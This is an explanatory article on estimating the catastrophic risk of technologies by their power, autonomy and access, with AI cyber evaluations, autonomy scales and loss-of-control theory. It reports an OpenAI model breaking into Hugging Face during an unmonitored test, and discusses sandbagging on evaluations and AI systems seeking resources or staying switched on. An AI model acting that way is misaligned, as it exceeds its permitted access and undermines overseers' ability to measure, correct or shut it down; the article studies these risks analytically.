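# How power, autonomy and access determine the catastrophic risk of a technology

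## The three factors and what counts as a catastrophe

The catastrophic risk of a technology is the chance that its use or failure will do harm on a very large scale, usually measured in deaths or money. Several fields that developed largely separately study such risks: existential risk research (on threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects), terrorism studies, research on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act on their own, and quantitative risk assessment, the branch of engineering that estimates the risk of accidents at reactors and chemical plants. Three properties of a technology recur in this work: power (how much harm one use can do), autonomy (how far the technology acts without a person deciding), and access (how many people can use it). This three-factor scheme draws on all of these fields and has no single author.

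Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Multiplying the two is the simplest way to combine them, but it gives the same result for ten certain deaths as for a one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths, even though a country that would absorb the first might not recover from the second. People who study catastrophes therefore often set a threshold T and estimate the probability that the harm H will exceed it within some period, written P(H > T). These estimates mean little unless both the threshold and the period are stated.

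### Power, autonomy and access

Power is how much harm a single use or failure of a technology can do. A car that leaves the road may kill a handful of people. The hydrogen bomb in the United States' 1954 Castle Bravo test was equivalent to about 1,000 Hiroshima bombs, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

Autonomy is how far a technology acts, spreads or continues without a person deciding each step. A thermostat has a little, since it runs the boiler all winter with nobody attending to it. A contagious virus has a great deal, since it keeps spreading without further decisions from the person who released it. A virus has no aims and makes no choices. When a system chooses its actions to pursue a goal, as a chess program chooses moves to win, this kind of autonomy is called agency.

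Access is how many people or groups can obtain a technology and make it work. Almost every household has kitchen knives, whereas only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom's imagined "easy nukes", which anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery, would be as powerful as nuclear weapons and as accessible as kitchen knives. Anyone can look up the genome of a dangerous virus, but only the few people who could use it to make a working virus count towards access.

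### Models, agents and open weights

An AI model is a program that turns inputs, such as a question or an image, into outputs. Its power depends on what it can do or help a person do. Its behaviour comes mostly from training and only in small part from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing capacity can run the model.

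An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act. The software gives the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model picks a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model finishes the task or someone stops it. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes systems that would take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and ask for clarification when they needed it, much as a good employee does.

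Narrower agents of this kind already do dangerous things. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company's Astra model can, "with the right tools and access", find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". By "access", OpenAI means what the system itself can reach. A better word for that is affordances, meaning the actions open to a system through its tools, permissions and connections. An engineer who cuts an agent's internet connection reduces its affordances but doesn't change access, which is the number of people who can use the agent.

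An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. Other models stay on the developer's computers and users reach them over the internet, so the developer can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the account. These are safeguards, measures that stop a harmful use or limit its damage. A user who has downloaded an open-weight model can switch off most of them. A developer that releases a model this way raises access in one step and cannot lower it again.

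### Where the scheme comes from

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, identified all three factors in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He compared these technologies with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century, which were powerful but required rare materials, guarded information or large installations. He thought the newer technologies would require only knowledge, which would put accidents and abuses within reach of individuals and small groups. He considered it worst that their products could copy themselves: "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many". Destructiveness, availability to small groups and self-replication correspond to power, access and autonomy, although self-replication is only one form of autonomy.

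Joy's categories have held up better than his forecasts. He thought molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost any product out of single molecules, were quite likely within twenty years, but none existed by 2020. He also quoted other people's guesses about the overall danger rather than trying to work it out from its parts. One was from the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more.

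Later writers mostly took up one or two of the factors. Bostrom links power to access, arguing that the more destruction a single incident causes, the harder the technology can be to use and still threaten civilisation. Amodei, drawing on Joy's essay, worries that AI will give the ability to kill on a large scale to people who until now had only the motive. He treats what AI systems might do on their own as a separate danger.

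*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) comes closest to the full scheme. It lists capability, autonomy and access among the conditions for a catastrophe that an autonomous AI brings about, though "external access" appears to mean the system's own access, or its affordances. The paper also objects to multiplying the factors in every case, because a person can do severe harm with a system that has almost no autonomy. This objection is sound, since a formula that multiplied by autonomy would put the risk from a nuclear warhead near zero. But the risk could still be estimated separately for each way a catastrophe can come about.

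### How high to set the threshold

Published thresholds for a catastrophe differ very widely. Bostrom, who asks what could devastate civilisation, sets his by the share of humanity that dies or by a long collapse of the world economy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, sets a threshold for "severe harm". The lowest of the three is in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The figures for SB 53 below come from the statute's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

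| Threshold | People | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 15 per cent of the world's population dead | World GDP down by more than half for over a decade |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| SB 53, from AGORA | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than 1 billion dollars of property in one incident |

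About eight billion people are alive, so 15 per cent is 1.2 billion, which is 24 million times California's figure. Most of the disasters that people remember fall between those two figures. The bombing of Hiroshima exceeds OpenAI's threshold but falls far short of Bostrom's. So does Covid-19, which killed well under one per cent of humanity.

The estimated risk of catastrophe can depend heavily on which definition is used. Suppose that a hypothetical technology leads to ten serious incidents a year, each independent of the others. Each incident has a one-in-ten chance of killing more than 50 people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing several thousand, and none comes near a billion deaths. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰) under California's death threshold, 1 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰) under OpenAI's, and zero under Bostrom's.

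The thresholds also differ in whether separate attacks can be added together. SB 53 counts each incident separately, so twenty attacks that killed 40 people each would not reach its threshold for deaths, while Bostrom allows many smaller attacks to add up to one devastation. SB 53 also requires that the AI model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. It excludes harm from information that a model gives out if people could find much the same information elsewhere. This exclusion is a rough test of uplift, which is how much a tool increases a person's chance of success, reach or number of attempts compared with what was already available.

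The thresholds differ largely because they have to justify different measures. Bostrom asks when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance or a much stronger world government, and only an enormous harm would do so. OpenAI's threshold affects whether the company holds back a product. California can set a low threshold because its law mostly requires paperwork from large developers, such as a published safety framework and a report of any critical safety incident within 15 days.

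These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. An earlier version of SB 53 set the line at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and legislators later halved it even though AI had not become more dangerous. OpenAI works with two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, uses more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars in damage, and allows for a different definition in the *Preparedness Framework*. That second definition may also change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the document. A probability of catastrophe is therefore nearly useless without its threshold, and probabilities from different sources can be compared only if their thresholds match.

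### Misuse, accident and loss of control

A technology can reach any of these thresholds by three routes, and the importance of each factor depends on the route. One route is misuse, in which a human user intends the harm. Power and access drive this risk, because the more people are able to do great harm, the more likely one of them wants to. Autonomy adds to the danger when it replaces skilled accomplices an attacker would otherwise have to recruit. Access is a poor guide to the risk when the users are states. Very few governments could launch a nuclear first strike, and Bostrom points out that whether one does depends far more on what it stands to gain or fears to lose.

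Nobody intends the harm in an accident. Before the Castle Bravo test, physicists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, and 8 at most, because they assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would react. Both reacted, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Its fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Power determines how much harm such a mistake can do, and wider access increases the number of people who could make one. Autonomy determines whether the harm ends with the event. The Castle Bravo explosion ended at once, but a virus that escaped from a laboratory could keep spreading for years.

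Loss of control is harm from a system that acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and prevents them from stopping it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Agency, affordances and power matter most for this kind of harm, which can occur even when access is close to nil. In 2026, an OpenAI model that the public had no access to broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. An escape like this counts as an accident if people can shut the system down once they notice, and as loss of control if the system prevents them.

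The routes can overlap. A criminal might direct an agent to attack one bank, then be unable to stop it from attacking others. Some harms fit none of the three routes. Global warming, for example, comes from millions of people who each contribute a little, so a method that starts from the harm of a single use is little help in assessing it.

The assessment starts with separate estimates of power, autonomy and access for a stated threshold and route. It then combines them into a probability and checks the result against technologies with a known record. The choice of which factor to limit comes last because it depends on which route contributes most of the risk. For example, tighter rules on who may use a model would not have helped Hugging Face.

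## Estimating power: how much harm one use can do

Estimating a technology's power means estimating H, the harm from a single use or failure, regardless of how often these events happen. H varies between events. For example, a gas leak at a chemical plant may kill nobody if the wind blows out to sea, but hundreds if it blows over a town. An assessor therefore needs a range of outcomes with a probability for each. From these, the assessor can calculate the share of uses that would do more harm than the threshold T, written P(H > T | one use).

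### From the worst credible outcome to a range

The assessor starts with the worst credible outcome. An outcome is credible if someone can describe every step that leads to it and give evidence for each one. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to a catastrophe into such steps (a hazard has real effects, the effects spread, and attempts to stop them fail) and warn that evidence for one step does not support the whole path. For example, proof that a laboratory can make a toxin does not show that anyone could spread it across a city.

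The next step is to estimate the harm from the worst outcome and from milder ones. For a gas leak, deaths equal the number of people exposed, times the share who would die without protection, times the share whom defences such as alarms, sealed rooms and evacuation fail to protect. The figures below are invented.

| Leak | People exposed | Would die without protection | Defences fail to protect | Deaths |
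|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500 | 2% | 20% | 2 |
| Serious | 5,000 | 5% | 40% | 100 |
| Worst credible | 20,000 | 10% | 50% | 1,000 |

Suppose that 90 per cent of leaks are ordinary, 9 per cent are serious and 1 per cent are the worst credible kind. The average is then about 21 deaths per leak, which is not close to the death toll of any of the three kinds, and the worst kind accounts for almost half of it. The share of leaks that count as catastrophes depends on the threshold, since one leak in ten causes more than 50 deaths but no single leak causes more than 2,000.

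Defences are easy to overrate because they often fail when they are most needed. A storm that breaks a gas tank may also cut off the sirens' electricity. Defences also change over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very rapid technological progress might bring, warns that one release of a future weapon could kill most people on Earth unless people had made large preparations, such as stockpiling hazmat suits. The same weapon would have far less power in a world that had the suits. An estimate of power should therefore state its date and the defences it assumes.

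Luck explains much of the variation in harm from accidents, but in misuse the user's skill matters too. The ceiling is the most harm an expert could do with a technology, and the typical result is the harm most people who tried would manage. An expert with a hacking tool might shut down a hospital's network, while most people who downloaded the same tool would not get past the login page. If the ceiling is below the threshold for catastrophe, no single use can cause one. If it is above, the assessor still has to estimate how many users would come near the ceiling.

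### The harm radius

The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, measures the most harm a technology could do by its harm radius, the number of people that one person could harm with it. The textbook gives about 5 people for a rock in the Stone Age, 100 for a bomb a few hundred years ago and 250,000 for a nuclear weapon in 1945. It gives almost 5 billion, or about 60 per cent of humanity, for a nuclear winter today, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. CeSIA sees an exponential trend in these numbers.

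The comparison shows the growth clearly, but its figures measure different things. One person can throw a rock, whereas the bombs of 1945 required a huge government programme and an aircrew. The figure of 250,000 covers two bombs, and is near the top of the estimates for Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined. A nuclear winter would take a war with many warheads, and most of the victims would starve. The harm radius also leaves out how people use a technology. Bostrom notes that there were 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War, yet nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki.

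Other measures have different flaws. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) plots the number of casualties a weapon can cause in an hour of use, so weapons that fire quickly score higher. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. That figure describes the whole stockpile, so it would rise if states built more of the same bombs. Harm per use is the better measure for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, because the number of uses enters the calculation separately.

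### When the makers are wrong

Even the people who build a technology can misjudge its power. The Castle Bravo bomb yielded almost twice the physicists' highest estimate because every figure in their range rested on the same false assumption about lithium. They needed to calculate what the yield would be if that assumption was wrong, rather than do more calculations that relied on it.

Yield was also an incomplete measure of harm. The area that a blast flattens grows more slowly than the yield, roughly as its two-thirds power, so a yield 2.5 times the forecast (15 megatons instead of 6) meant only about 1.8 times the area. The harm to people came from fallout, and how much there was and where it landed also depended on the wind and on how close to the ground the bomb exploded.

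### The offence-defence balance

The harm from one use also depends on whether defenders have the technology. A program that finds flaws in software can help a criminal break in, but it can also help the developer fix the flaws first. The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked how this balance shifts when both sides invest more, or when better tools make their efforts more effective.

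Their model of software attacks starts with N flaws that nobody has found. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender are equally good at finding them. If each finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 flaws that the defender missed. That number rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. Better tools therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where the defender's line has gaps until its army is large enough to cover the whole front.

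In the software model, no new flaws appear and a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. In practice, developers keep adding code and many organisations are slow to install fixes, so attackers may keep their advantage for longer. But similar tools tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous, but they expect it to favour defence in the long run if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

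This pattern depends on the defender eventually being able to cover every line of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that is unlikely in missile defence, and they leave attacks with pathogens to later work. It may also be unlikely for pathogens, because identifying a dangerous virus protects few people until someone has made, tested and distributed a vaccine, whereas a developer can copy a software fix to millions of machines at almost no cost.

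Writers also disagree about how far the balance can shift. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares fears of a badly upset balance to the failed forecasts that civilisation would collapse as oil ran short. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok finds some reassurance in the long-run rate of deaths in conflict, which has no clear trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The history of nuclear weapons supports this objection. They made it far easier to destroy a city than to defend one, yet the death rate in war did not rise after 1945.

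### From test results to capability thresholds

Developers can't directly test how many people an AI model would kill, so they test what the model can do and infer the harm. They begin with a threat, such as a novice making a known biological weapon, and describe the ability a model would need to make that threat serious. This level of ability is a capability threshold, and reaching it calls for stronger safeguards. Developers then choose tests that stand in for the ability and ask experts whether the results mean the model has reached the threshold.

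OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability: High, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, which could open unprecedented new ones. One of the company's cyber tests is capture-the-flag, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High.

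Within a year, Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the next level, Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, it had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The definition of Critical contains no test score, so OpenAI had to use its judgement.

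Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) sets thresholds for biology and AI research. The table lists these alongside OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber.

| Area | Developer | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
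| New chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic | Let a well-funded team do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Cyber | OpenAI | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a high-level goal alone |
| AI research | Anthropic | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or plausibly be a major cause of a doubling in the pace of AI progress |

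These thresholds measure access and autonomy as well as power. A model that helps novices make known weapons mostly widens access, since experts could already do the same harm. A model that helps invent new weapons raises the maximum harm one use can do, and Anthropic's threshold covers weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of Covid-19. The words "without human intervention" in OpenAI's definition concern autonomy. Automated AI research does no direct harm, but Anthropic includes it because faster progress could bring all the other threats very quickly. An assessor who treated every threshold as a measure of power would count access and autonomy twice.

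The thresholds have also changed. In March 2025, Anthropic introduced a separate level for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. The 2026 table has no such level, although Anthropic writes that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

### How much power Claude Mythos Preview added

It can be hard to tell how much power a new model adds, even with plenty of evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates two things an attacker needs to do: find a flaw in a program, and exploit it, which means working out how to use the flaw to crash the program or take control of it.

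The gain in exploitation was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports continued improvement in capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

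The evidence on finding flaws was mixed. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to 100 million dollars in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked code library, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier AI tools.

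Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws in practice. It raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, which saves defenders time, partly because it could check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. Attackers may still gain more than defenders from better exploitation, since a defender can often fix a flaw without exploiting it. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

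Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that some people in cybersecurity thought the wider response to Mythos was overblown. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) found that early users still needed skilled people to direct the models and check their results. These reports describe typical results shortly after a restricted release, and they were soon outdated. By September, OpenAI had judged that Astra could find and exploit flaws without a person guiding each step.

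The faster a technology improves, the sooner any estimate of its power goes out of date. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. At the faster rate, ability on AISI's measure would grow almost sixfold in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, though it was unclear whether the jump would last.

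### Why test results can mislead

Benchmarks leave out many of the obstacles an attacker would face in causing real harm. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, gives the model a description of each flaw and switches off the standard security protections, which ExploitBench leaves on. An ExploitGym score is therefore closer to an estimate of power before subtracting defences. Benchmarks can also become too easy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar on several older ones because both scored close to the maximum.

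Scores also depend on how many attempts the testers allow. Many benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on a single try, but for one of its capture-the-flag scores, OpenAI counts a task as solved if any of 12 tries succeeds. A model that solved each task on one try in five would score 20 per cent by the first method and 93 per cent by the second (1 − 0.8¹²), if the tries were independent. The second method is the better guide when an attacker can easily keep trying, but the first is better when a single failure would alert the defenders.

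Testers may also fail to draw out a model's full ability, which researchers call under-elicitation. A model may do better with more computing time, better tools or clearer instructions. In AISI's simulated attacks, the older model GPT-4o stopped improving long before it had used 10 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For newer models, Epoch AI used only results from runs with 100 million tokens. A test with a low token limit could miss much of what those models can do.

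A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and lists it as a research area, and Anthropic warns that AI may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. Under-elicitation and sandbagging both make a model look weaker than it is, so a high score is better evidence of danger than a low score is of safety.

The power of general-purpose systems is also hard to estimate because nobody can list all their uses. A warhead has very few uses, but an AI model has so many that an estimate covers only the threats someone has thought to test. Developers disagree about which threats to include. OpenAI has a threshold for cyber capabilities, while Anthropic's table has no row for them, even though Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. OpenAI handles the risks of persuasion outside its framework.

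### Capability and power

Even a perfect test would measure only capability, which is what a system can do when it has the means. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that capability is different from power, the ability to change the world. They say AI gains power as people and institutions adopt it and give it resources, which tends to be slow and leaves room for restrictions. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly write that a system's effects depend on what it is allowed to do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it, as well as on its capability.

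One reply is that a group may already have money and a laboratory and lack only the knowledge. In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen argues that the basic danger of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is the raw power it would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. A capable system might also take resources that nobody gave it, as the OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face.

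How well test results indicate a system's power depends on the threat. Someone using a system that can design a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials and someone to do the physical work. Using a system to exploit software takes little more than a computer and an internet connection, which most users already have. Test results are a better guide to power for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, where the estimate also has to include the chance that a user could obtain everything else needed.

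## Estimating autonomy: how much the technology does without a person

The more autonomous a technology is, the fewer human decisions stand between its first use and the harm. Someone who attacks a crowd with a knife decides on every blow, while someone who releases a contagious virus makes one decision that may lead to a million infections. To estimate autonomy, an assessor lists the steps between first use and harm and notes which ones still require a person's decision. The assessor also estimates how likely each person is to stop the harm, because a guard who waves everyone through adds very little safety.

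### Three kinds of autonomy

Pathogens and computer worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) are self-spreading, because they reach new victims without further help. The usual measure of spread is the reproduction number R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. If R is 2, one case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection (2²⁰). If R is 0.9, one case leads to an average of ten cases in total, including the first (1 / (1 − 0.9)), and the outbreak dies out. A small change in R near 1 can therefore matter more than a large change in how deadly each infection is.

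Speed matters too, because a faster technology leaves people less time to respond. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore and colleagues found that the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

Automated action is a different kind of autonomy. A landmine explodes when someone steps on it, and a more complex weapon can select its own targets, without anyone approving the individual act. These weapons don't copy themselves, so their number limits the harm, but a few people can run a great many at once. They also replace people who might refuse orders. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through three officers, each with an independent one-in-four chance of refusing. The order would get through 42 per cent of the time (0.75³), but it would always get through if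 machines that always obey replaced all three officers.

Unlike a landmine, a system with agency can look for another way when its first attempt fails. It can take the place of the willing accomplices an attacker would otherwise need. It may also end up pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, which would make it an additional actor.

| Kind of autonomy | Example | How it adds to risk |
|---|---|---|
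| Self-spreading | Virus, computer worm | One release can reach millions, and the person responsible can't call it back |
| Automated action | Weapon that selects its own targets | Nobody is there to refuse, and many attacks can happen quickly |
| Agency | AI agent that plans an attack | An attacker needs fewer willing helpers, and the system may pursue a goal of its own |

A technology can combine different kinds of autonomy. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, spread by itself and acted automatically, but it had no agency because people chose the target and planned the operation.

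### What loss of control requires

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) breaks agency down into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence covers what a system knows and how well it reasons, affordances are its means of acting, and goal-directedness is how far it tries to bring about particular outcomes rather than just answer questions. All three come in degrees, and on this account loss of control requires all of them. An intelligent system with a goal but no way to act can't do much. A system with goals and tools but little intelligence is easy to outwit, and one without goals has no reason to resist its operators.

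If that is right, reducing any one of the three should reduce the danger. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting an AI's knowledge to one field, narrowing the actions it can take or letting it plan only a short way ahead. Their own proposal is a non-agentic AI that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

Dangerous goals can arise without anyone intending them. People may word an instruction badly, so that a system follows it literally but defeats its purpose. A system may also learn a goal that fits every example in its training but leads to the wrong behavior in new situations. Bengio and colleagues add that staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a system could pursue both even if its main goal were harmless. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that resources and continued operation could become useful to a system, but think this depends on the system and its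 constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a similar list in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which focuses on systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering or persuasion. Strategic awareness means having a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. A chess program plans well but has no such picture, so it would never try to stop someone from unplugging it.

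Carlsmith's list has no separate entry for affordances. This difference affects how much safety an operator can expect from restricting a system's tools. A capable system can give itself new affordances, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so restricting its tools protects less as capability rises. An operator therefore can't count on making a very intelligent system safe by giving it almost nothing to act with, and an assessor shouldn't treat the three parts as independent.

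People can do great harm with a system that has little autonomy, because they can supply whatever it lacks, as the people behind Stuxnet supplied its target and its plan. Such harm is misuse, so it doesn't refute the claim by Bengio and colleagues, which is about loss of control.

An increase in agency can raise the risks of misuse and loss of control together. People who direct a tool step by step can supervise only a limited number of copies, and they have to communicate with each other, which police can detect. An agent that plans for itself removes much of the need for this supervision and communication, but it may also be harder for its user to stop.

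### Autonomy as a design choice

Companies and researchers use the word "agent" for very different systems. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition and proposed scoring each system on five dimensions: autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, interaction with the environment, learning, and consistency over time. The label "agent" is therefore poor evidence of how closely people supervise a product.

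In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) measure autonomy by the user's role. They describe how, at each of five levels, an agent might handle the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps on request, for example by summarising a report |
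| 2 | Collaborator | The user and agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and feedback |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, and asks only when it is stuck or about to take an important step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch it or switch it off |

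Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, because the model, its tools and its environment are the same at every level of autonomy. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult the user before each action, or let a simple agent with only a calculator run all day unsupervised. Most benchmarks measure whether an agent completes a task alone, so they show how much autonomy it could handle rather than how much it has.

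This separation is useful, but it holds only if the agent stays within its limits and the user keeps the developer's settings. Many products let users choose how often the agent asks permission, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove these requests. To estimate the risk of misuse, an assessor should assume the highest level of autonomy that a malicious user could set. For accidents, the levels that ordinary users choose are a better guide.

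In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examine how risk changes as autonomy rises. Their scale of autonomy runs from a model whose output doesn't affect what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code. They collected statements about agents from products, industry surveys, news and research, and sorted the benefits and risks by the values affected, such as privacy and efficiency.

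They found that risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy. One reason is that errors build up over several steps, so a small early mistake can lead to a much larger one. Also, developers can block dangerous actions while they control what code an agent can run, but an agent that writes its own code can cause breaches they didn't foresee. Some benefits also grow, including efficiency and the range of help an agent can offer. Other problems, such as false statements by the underlying model, exist at every level of autonomy, though more autonomy often makes them worse.

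Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy and recommend systems that keep some human control. They give good reasons to expect risk to rise with autonomy, but they didn't measure the increase, either by counting accidents or by comparing agents at different levels in an experiment. Their scale can also give a different rating from Feng and colleagues' scale. A coding agent that writes and runs new programs could be near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, even if its user reads and approves every command. An assessor needs to know both what the agent could do and who could prevent it.

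### Task time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how difficult a task an AI agent can finish alone. It pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on each task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it would succeed half the time. One way to write the curve that METR fits is

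chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of finishing a 3-hour task and a 33 per cent chance of finishing a 24-hour one.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often mistake it for the length of time the agent can work unsupervised. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks at its 50 per cent horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

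Time horizons have grown so quickly that METR has run short of tasks long enough to measure them. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that they had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. But the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

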